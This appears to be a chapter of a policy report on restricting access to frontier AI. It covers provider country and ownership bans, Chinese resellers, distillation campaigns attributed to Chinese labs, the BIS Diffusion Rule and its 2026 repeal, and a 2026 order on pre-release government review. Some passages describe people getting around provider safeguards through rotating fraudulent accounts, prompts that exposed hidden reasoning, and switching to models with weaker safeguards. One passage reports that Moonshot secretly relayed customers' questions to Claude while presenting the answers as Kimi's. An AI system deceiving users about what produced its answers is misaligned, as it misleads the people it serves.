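| Network address | Where the last computer to pass on the request is | Where the user is |
| Phone number | That somebody could receive a message on that number at sign-up | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Card and billing address | Which country's bank issued the card | Whether the cardholder is the user, or knows about the payment |
| Photo ID and selfie | That a person matching the document took part in the check | Whom that person works for or will share the account with |
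| Ownership records | Who holds the shares on paper | Who controls the company in practice |

All of these checks concern the account holder. If the holder passes on requests for other people, the provider learns nothing about them.

The checks also catch people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers may have trouble logging in while travelling and may still see an error after they return. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning about traffic from unsupported regions and tried to comply, but had several API keys for different projects and could not tell which was responsible.

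### OpenAI's cut-off in 2024

OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, but its early blocking was inconsistent. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* cites developers in China who said the ChatGPT website rejected Chinese network addresses while the API often accepted them. Chinese companies built products using the API.

In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions from 9 July. It did not explain the timing, but Lu suggests several possible reasons. Earlier that year OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to hackers linked to China and other states, and it may have worried that Chinese developers were training models on its answers. The US government was also moving towards tighter rules and had proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who rent computing power.

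Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, kept selling the same models to Chinese businesses through its Azure cloud service. According to OODA Loop, Microsoft said eligible customers in China could still use models hosted outside the country. On the day news of OpenAI's emails spread, Microsoft's official account on the Chinese app WeChat published a guide to moving from OpenAI to Azure. Applicants had to supply company details or a work email address, and customers told Lu that access was fairly easy to get. Some said they had used the service to train their own models, which Microsoft said broke its terms.

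Lu attributes the difference to incentives, because OpenAI had no sales targets to meet in China and Microsoft had a large business there to protect. A ban by one seller cannot keep a model out of a country if another seller offers it there. Lu expected the cut-off to mostly affect developers of apps built on ChatGPT and Chinese developers who trained their own models on OpenAI's answers.

Under OpenAI's current policy, anyone who uses its services in an unsupported place, or offers them there, may lose their account. OpenAI's *Business terms* also forbid customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys. Google publishes a similar list of supported regions for its Gemini API, which did not include mainland China in 2025.

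### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic became the first major US AI company to extend its country ban to foreign subsidiaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Anthropic argued that a company controlled by an authoritarian state would find it hard to resist official demands, regardless of where it operated or what its staff personally wanted.

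Suppose a software company has all its staff, servers and customers in Singapore, and a company headquartered in Shanghai owns 60% of it. Before the rule, the firm could buy access to Claude because Anthropic serves Singapore. Now it cannot, because a company from an unsupported region owns more than half of it. Moving to London or showing that it only makes scheduling software for dental offices would not restore its access.

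If the Shanghai company reduces its stake to 45%, the firm falls below the threshold but could still be barred. The rule covers any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, and Anthropic says that this "includes" firms more than 50% owned from there. With 45% of the votes, the Shanghai company could still choose the board if hundreds of small investors held the rest, but probably not if one Singaporean family did. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic would decide such a case.

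The rule also counts indirect ownership, which can be hard to calculate. The Shanghai company might own 60% of a Malaysian holding company that owns 75% of the Singapore firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives 45%, but the Shanghai company has a majority at each step and so controls the firm. Companies can also hide an owner behind a nominee, a person or firm that holds shares on someone else's behalf.

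The announcement does not mention nationality. A Chinese citizen working in Singapore for a Singaporean-owned company can use Claude there, but a Singaporean employed by the 60% subsidiary cannot use it at work.

### The resale market

People in China can buy access to Claude from resellers, known there as transfer stations. A reseller runs a server abroad, forwards customers' requests through accounts it controls, and takes payment through Chinese apps. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller switches to another. According to Qian, separate suppliers provide the accounts, and the customers include students, professors, hobbyists and programmers.

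Resellers can charge as little as a tenth of Anthropic's price. They share subscriptions between customers and collect free trial credits, and some use stolen payment cards. Some also cheat their customers by answering with a cheaper model than the one advertised. In an audit of 17 resellers by the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, which Qian cites, a model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real one.

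Resellers can also keep every question and answer that passes through their servers. Programming sessions make good training material because they record long chains of work on real problems. Chinese developers told Qian that resellers made their real profit by selling these records, although Qian could not confirm how common such sales were.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the US government can do much about this market. Ordinary users finance it, so stopping a few AI laboratories would not remove the demand. Uren thinks penalizing particular companies would be a better deterrent, but notes that Washington had held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

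### Claims of large-scale distillation

In February 2026 all three leading US developers said others were copying their models through distillation. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on US laboratories, Computer Weekly reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the most detailed accusation, attributing 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers.

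Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusation to seven developers:

| Developer | Exchanges in the February statement | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not mentioned | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
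| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not mentioned | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not mentioned | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not mentioned | No count; bought transcripts from data sellers |

The counts cover different periods, and part of the increase may come from better detection. They also include activity other than collecting training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, and its customers thought the answers came from its Kimi model.

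Spreading requests over many accounts makes them harder to spot. In a June letter to US lawmakers that Uren describes, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, from more than 25,000 accounts. These overlap in time with the 151 million in the table, so the two figures should not be added. The average was about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could send. At its peak, however, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or around 850 each. Anthropic looks for repeated patterns across accounts because a single request can look normal.

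OpenAI described a much smaller campaign on 30 September. Users had gotten its models to reveal their internal reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides because it is useful for training a competitor. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it did not know whether all of the activity was connected.

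### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the February statement. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry.

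In July the US government accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its main model. China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September three US agencies issued a joint warning about distillation. China's Commerce Ministry responded that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

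Some people outside the Chinese government and the companies involved also had doubts. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers said there was no evidence for the claim about that model, and that some credited its technical innovations. Johnson also found no technical evidence in OpenAI's attribution, and OpenAI declined to provide any "for security reasons".

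Anthropic has explained more of its reasoning, saying that it linked accounts through shared network addresses, payment methods and timing, matched data from requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders cannot check the records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But Just Security considers OpenAI's separate account of DeepSeek's conduct consistent with Anthropic's, and the large resale market makes it plausible that Chinese laboratories got around the block.

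It is much less clear how much distillation contributes to the quality of Chinese models. Anthropic says its own experiments showed significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but that does not show how much Alibaba or Moonshot gained. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned the distillation of rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance is not among the seven companies that Anthropic accused. If the report is right, distillation saves time, but a Chinese developer can choose to do without it.

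### Products held back from the European Union

Companies also withhold AI products from the European Union, for reasons unrelated to hostile governments. In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories but left out the EU, where Ireland's data protection regulator had questions about privacy. Google gave users more information and more control over their data, and launched Bard in the EU that July.

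Meta withheld models from Europe for longer. In 2024 it said it would not release new models there that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its Llama 3.2 licence barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using those versions directly, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Since the weights could be downloaded elsewhere, Meta relied on European companies to obey the licence.

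On a map of available countries, a regulatory delay can look like a security block, but an excluded European customer is in a different position from a Chinese one. Google was willing to serve Europeans once it had satisfied the regulator, and it did so within about two months. Under Anthropic's ownership rule, the 60% subsidiary can gain access only by changing its owners. A company may exaggerate a legal obstacle to put pressure on regulators, so its explanation for a delay is not conclusive.

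### What the blocks have changed

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many customers it cut off. Chinese competitors tried to win these customers after OpenAI's emails in 2024. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Moonshot and others offered free help with switching, Zhipu added 150 million free tokens, and Baidu made its best model free for the first time. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) says the absence of US products has spurred the growth of Chinese ones. That is plausible, and Lu notes that Baidu's share of the Chinese search market rose from under 60% to over 70% around the time Google left in 2010. But Chinese AI companies were growing quickly anyway, so it is hard to say how much the blocks contributed.

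Many developers didn't want to switch. Lu observed that people who put up with unreliable connections to reach OpenAI's models must have thought them much better than the local ones. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, engineers and academics in China said they still preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code after Anthropic's ban. Large companies that obey the rules or fear a lawsuit probably did lose access, but students willing to pay a reseller did not.

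There is no sign that misuse fell after the ownership rule took effect. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, when the rule was already in force. A group the company links to Russian state espionage used Claude against Ukrainian and other European targets, although Anthropic does not serve Russia. A Chinese app studio used resellers to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. In one 30-day check, Anthropic found about 35 research projects linked to state institutions in hostile countries, though most were ordinary civilian science. The report has no comparable figures from before the rule, so misuse might have been higher without it.

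A block can also make misuse harder to detect. Qian points out that when people use a model through a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's account, where a dangerous request may be mixed with thousands of harmless ones. Anthropic describes one case in which the user was not trying to get around its ban. The user, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of one person, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude.

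Removing the block would have drawbacks too. A Chinese laboratory could then buy access to Claude openly in large volumes, and Anthropic would have to distinguish distillation from ordinary business use without the warning signs that false accounts provide. The block forces laboratories to use accounts that Anthropic can close, and Anthropic can demand identification when it suspects resale. In the Alibaba case, though, closing one group of nearly 5,000 accounts only moved the traffic to another group.

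Controls on the models themselves seem to have worked better. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted users could reach. This helps explain why Mosk found such a wide gap between Glasswing members and Chinese firms despite the resale market. Zhipu did get access to Fable, which was on general sale, and tried to copy its hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, the cybersecurity safeguards that apply to every Fable user spoiled the results, so Zhipu turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker.

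## The AI Diffusion Rule and its country tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide which countries to serve. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set limits by country for the whole American AI industry. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups of countries, each with different access to advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of commercial technology, never enforced it. In November 2026 BIS removed most of the rule but kept some of its ideas.

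### Three groups of countries

Since 2022 the United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and it later added other countries it considered risky. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement to the whole world, then made exceptions for buyers it trusted:

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
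|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan | No licence needed if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules | No licence needed if the storage site was secure |
| Middle | Most other countries | Licence normally granted until the country reached a cap | Licence normally refused |
| Embargoed | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

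Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120. BIS's criteria for the trusted group were that the government had measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted to other countries, and that local companies were likely to use AI in ways that served US and allied interests. The group included ten of the European Union's 27 members, but not Poland or Portugal, although both belong to NATO. Switzerland, Israel and Singapore were also excluded.

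BIS considered both a buyer's location and where the company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, so a data centre in Berlin owned by a company in Dubai would not have received Germany's exemption. BIS had applied the same test to Chinese-owned companies abroad since 2023, two years before Anthropic adopted its ownership rule.

### The arithmetic of the caps

BIS needed a common unit for chips of different speeds. It used total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates for each chip as

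TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The bit length adjusts for precision, because a chip does more work multiplying 16-bit numbers than 8-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence or an exception, as did some slower chips with high performance for their area.

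Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. At 15,824 TPP per H100, that equals 49,924 H100s, close to the 50,000 advanced chips given in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The cap didn't count chips bought before 2025 or chips that broke or moved elsewhere. A government could double its country's cap by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips.

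Other limits in the rule convert in the same way:

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without a licence, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
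| The same operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The 1,700 chips available without a licence would have been enough for a university or a hospital group, but not for training a leading model. BIS used 10²⁶ computing operations as the threshold for the most capable models. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 1,700 H100s would need almost five years to perform that many operations, while a single cluster of 50,000 would need about two months. On hardware alone, a middle-group country could therefore have used its full cap to train a model that BIS, in early 2025, considered dangerous. But BIS expected leading developers to build much larger clusters by 2027, and it wanted the middle group to be able to train models less advanced than the leading ones of the time.

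### Approved data centre operators

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", a data centre operator that BIS had checked in advance. Companies from the United States and the other trusted countries could apply for universal status, which would let them build anywhere outside the embargoed group under a single approval. National status covered one country at a time and was also open to companies from the middle group, though approval could depend on an arrangement between their government and the US government.

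Universal operators had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the trusted group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company with a million H100s could have installed up to 250,000 of them across the middle group, including up to 70,000 in Brazil. Those 70,000 would have exceeded Brazil's national cap, which applied only to buyers without universal status.

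The quarterly limits in the table applied to national operators, whose hardware did not count against the national cap. BIS set these limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought leading developers would need. This deliberately delayed diffusion by limiting hardware instead of delaying a model's release.

In return, operators had to accept security conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces. Their data centres had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless the site had an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government,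 military or intelligence services. They also had to account for their chips twice a year.

Operators that stored model weights also had to restrict any connection fast enough to copy out the weights in six months or less. They had to limit it to a narrow interface, such as one that only returned the model's answers. For a one-terabyte model, that speed would be about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

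Besides guarding chips and files, operators had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. This would have protected the data centres from tampering, but it would also have taken sales from Huawei. Operators also had to make sure that nobody used their chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

The rule was closer to the nuclear bargain than the company controls described earlier, because a middle-group country knew roughly what it could have, what it had to promise to get more, and who would check. But Washington alone set the terms, and the rule included a procedure for doubling a country's cap but none for joining the trusted group.

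### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule also added AI models to the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods and technology that can require an export licence. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it generally perform better. It said it would consider better measures as they appeared. A fixed threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve.

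BIS planned to refuse most applications to send such weights to companies from outside the trusted countries. It reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the file once could permanently keep the model's full abilities and pass them on. Companies from trusted countries could store weights in middle-group countries without a licence if the facility was secure. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law, so a French developer using Nvidia hardware could have needed US permission to send its own model to a customer in India.

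Under US law, an export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shares controlled technology with a Brazilian engineer who is there on a work visa, the law counts that as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the trusted group from this part of the weights control, so an Indian engineer at a US laboratory could have kept working with the weights. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, included Anthropic's own foreign staff.

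The control did not apply to open-weight models. A US developer could publish a model for anyone to download, but would have needed a licence to send the same file privately to a hospital in Brazil. BIS justified the exemption by saying that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that open models helped small companies and safety researchers. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, reasoning that anyone could already download something better.

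That last exemption would have covered more and more models as open developers caught up. If open models trailed closed ones by only three months, as Raschka measured in December 2026, BIS would have controlled the weights of only the newest closed models.

The rule did not cover ordinary API use. BIS wanted to control where weights and large clusters were physically located, and wrote that people worldwide could still use even the most advanced models through apps and APIs. This government policy of structured access fitted BIS's long-standing interpretation of the law. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had historically held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export, provided they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. The government's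 order of June 2026 reopened the question of whether API use of a model can be an export.

### Safety, leadership and the objections

BIS justified the rule on grounds of safety and national advantage. It cited assessments by US intelligence and homeland security officials that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and strengthen surveillance. It also cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Slower diffusion would give officials time to study each generation of models, and developers time to add safeguards, before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread. OpenAI had made much the same argument for releasing GPT-2 in stages.

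BIS cited the 2018 export control law to support its claim that US security "requires that the United States maintain technological leadership" in AI. Some provisions are easier to explain as ways to keep that lead than as safety measures. For example, a US company could keep only half its computing power outside the United States, though a data centre in Norway is not obviously more likely to help a bioterrorist than one in Texas. BIS argued that theft is possible even in an allied country with good export controls, but that risk alone would not explain a limit of half.

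Industry groups and US partners and allies protested the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Allies in the middle group had reason to feel slighted. A company in Warsaw would have faced a national cap that a competitor in Berlin would not, although both operate in the EU's single market. BIS published its criteria for the trusted group but no scores, so the Polish government could not tell which criterion it had failed.

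Chipmakers stood to lose sales in countries that reached their caps, and any large customer outside the trusted group would have needed a licence or prior approval. Licence applications had to include a firm purchase order, and licences would normally expire after a year. Critics also argued that a country that could not count on American chips would have a reason to invest in Chinese ones, and Washington would then have less influence over how that country used AI.

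Cloud companies would have had to plan their data centres around the percentage limits and notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new site. But the large American ones also stood to gain, because a bank in a capped country that could not get enough chips could still rent computing power from a US company with universal status.

The government argued that the limits would affect few buyers. The White House said the cap left enough computing power for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. Small orders needed no licence, approved operators could far exceed the national cap, and API access was unaffected. These points address the complaint that the rule would deprive ordinary users of AI. They are a weaker response to countries that wanted their own leading AI developers, because the rule was designed partly to keep such countries a generation behind.

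Because BIS never enforced the rule, there is no evidence that it would have stopped chips from reaching China, or that it would have pushed buyers towards Huawei.

### Unenforced in 2025, repealed in 2026

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration's BIS told its enforcement officers not to enforce it. BIS promised to repeal the rule formally and issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text, including 4E091, stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although people often describe the May 2025 decision as the rule's repeal.

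Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, even if the buyer was in another country. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. After BIS promised not to enforce the rule, it received questions about whether the promise had also suspended the older requirement (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered on 31 May 2026, a year after the promise, that the requirement remained fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A company that had assumed the whole Diffusion Rule was gone could have broken the law by selling advanced chips without a licence to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

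Meanwhile the new administration was trying to sell more American AI abroad. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, an executive order of July 2025, called for exporting complete packages of US AI technology so that other countries would adopt American systems and standards. The Diffusion Rule had also sought American leadership, but by rationing the technology. In January 2026 the administration also loosened its policy towards China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would review licence applications for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, the H100's successor, case by case instead of normally refusing them.

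BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The repeal removed 4E091 and several of the licence exceptions. It also replaced the worldwide licence requirement with the earlier one, which covered only certain groups of countries.

### The November 2026 rule

The same document closed a gap that the caps had addressed only indirectly. BIS had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover computing power provided over the internet, so a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent them in another country. BIS (2026) says the new rule brings remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

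An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or to those companies' subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

Suppose a data centre in Poland has 5,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so a supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a licence. Renting out 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, would stay below the threshold. Splitting the 1,000 chips between two sites that share work over a network would still require a licence, because BIS adds linked data centres together. If the subsidiary becomes a customer only after the chips have arrived, the change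 of use can itself require a licence. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS wants to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models on US chips, according to the rule's text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The threshold is far below the computing power needed for such training. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A low threshold makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals, but it will also apply to companies that rent chips to run a shopping app or fine-tune a small model. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for industry during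 the comment period, which runs until January 2027.

Enforcement depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. BIS expects suppliers to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which is as difficult for a chipmaker as it is for Anthropic. According to Wiley's alert, the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier exemption for cloud services but does not end it.

The rule also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere. All five had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, but most other countries in that group, such as Poland and Switzerland, no longer face a general licence requirement or a cap.

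This narrower system keeps several of the older ideas about tiers. BIS still measures computing power in TPP, ranks countries by the risk of diversion and considers a buyer's parent company as well as its address. It kept the Diffusion Rule's worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, and the exception for companies that manufacture or store chips. It also still favours American companies by exempting buyers with a US headquarters or parent from the new licence requirement for the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor therefore needs a licence for its chips, while an American company building one there does not, unless it plans to rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers.

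## Government review before release and the choice of first users

US export rules on chips affect which countries can run large models. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to let the government test a new model shortly before its release and then help choose who gets it next.

An earlier draft was shelved in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, but cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks objected. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) observed that a few late phone calls were enough to stop the draft, even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority over the industry. The order Trump signed was nearly identical, but it cut the government's maximum preview period from 90 days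 to 30.

### From classified test to trusted partners

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a procedure with four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask about models they are still building.
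3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though many news reports describe them as a wait before public release. The public therefore waits through the government's preview and then the partners' period of exclusive access, which the order does not limit.

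The order's threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would not meet the definition even if it could help someone design a biological virus.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits the order but not the government's other legal powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign access to two Anthropic models. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that fails to become a trusted partner cannot sue under it.

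### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

In late June, before the procedure was ready, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

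OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview at writing exploits and used about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

The preview began on 26 June. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026), about 20 partners took part and the government approved each one. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which is weaker than saying that officials approved them. But the government had requested the limit, so OpenAI would have had little reason to keep a customer that officials opposed.

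OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and cyber defenders. The company reluctantly accepted a short delay, which it saw as the surest way to a wide release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had planned an open launch.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration gave the company a "green light" on 7 July. A White House official disputed the phrase and said no such permission was "required or granted". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

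Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 13 days made the model safer. Altman endorsed government testing in principle, provided the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

### Who chooses the partners

Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked the members of their own cybersecurity programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the White House was taking over this choice. One person said companies would need explicit government approval for the partners in future rollouts.

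The reported mechanism was Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the administration launched that week. The June order had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and gave it no authority over who may use a model. But a source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would let the White House decide which companies could have new models.

A White House official answered that the government does not approve releases, that all testing is voluntary, and that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a company may be legally free to ignore officials' wishes and still decide that doing so would be unwise. The order also provides for choosing partners jointly, so CNBC described a shift from the government helping to choose partners to it making the final decision.

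Anthropic's later rules suggest that the US government's role has varied by model and by customer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September only to a set of US organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to widen access. Its Cyber Verification Program, which now covers Mythos 5.2, mentions government review of individual applications only for the top tier. Anthropic's published terms no longer reflect any White House plan to approve every user of such models, if there ever was one.

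### A framework that stayed secret

The administration said it had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

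Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, reports their account that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several offices carry out the review. Developers should submit versions close to the one they plan to release, and the models stay in high-security environments that log who uses them.

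The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets this as a possible restriction on the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which release rules usually miss even though a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

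The framework says that nothing in it should restrict open models once their developers have released them. The review therefore cannot restrict the models that nobody can recall, including those from China. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. A voluntary review depends on companies wanting to please the US government, and a laboratory in Beijing doesn't want to.

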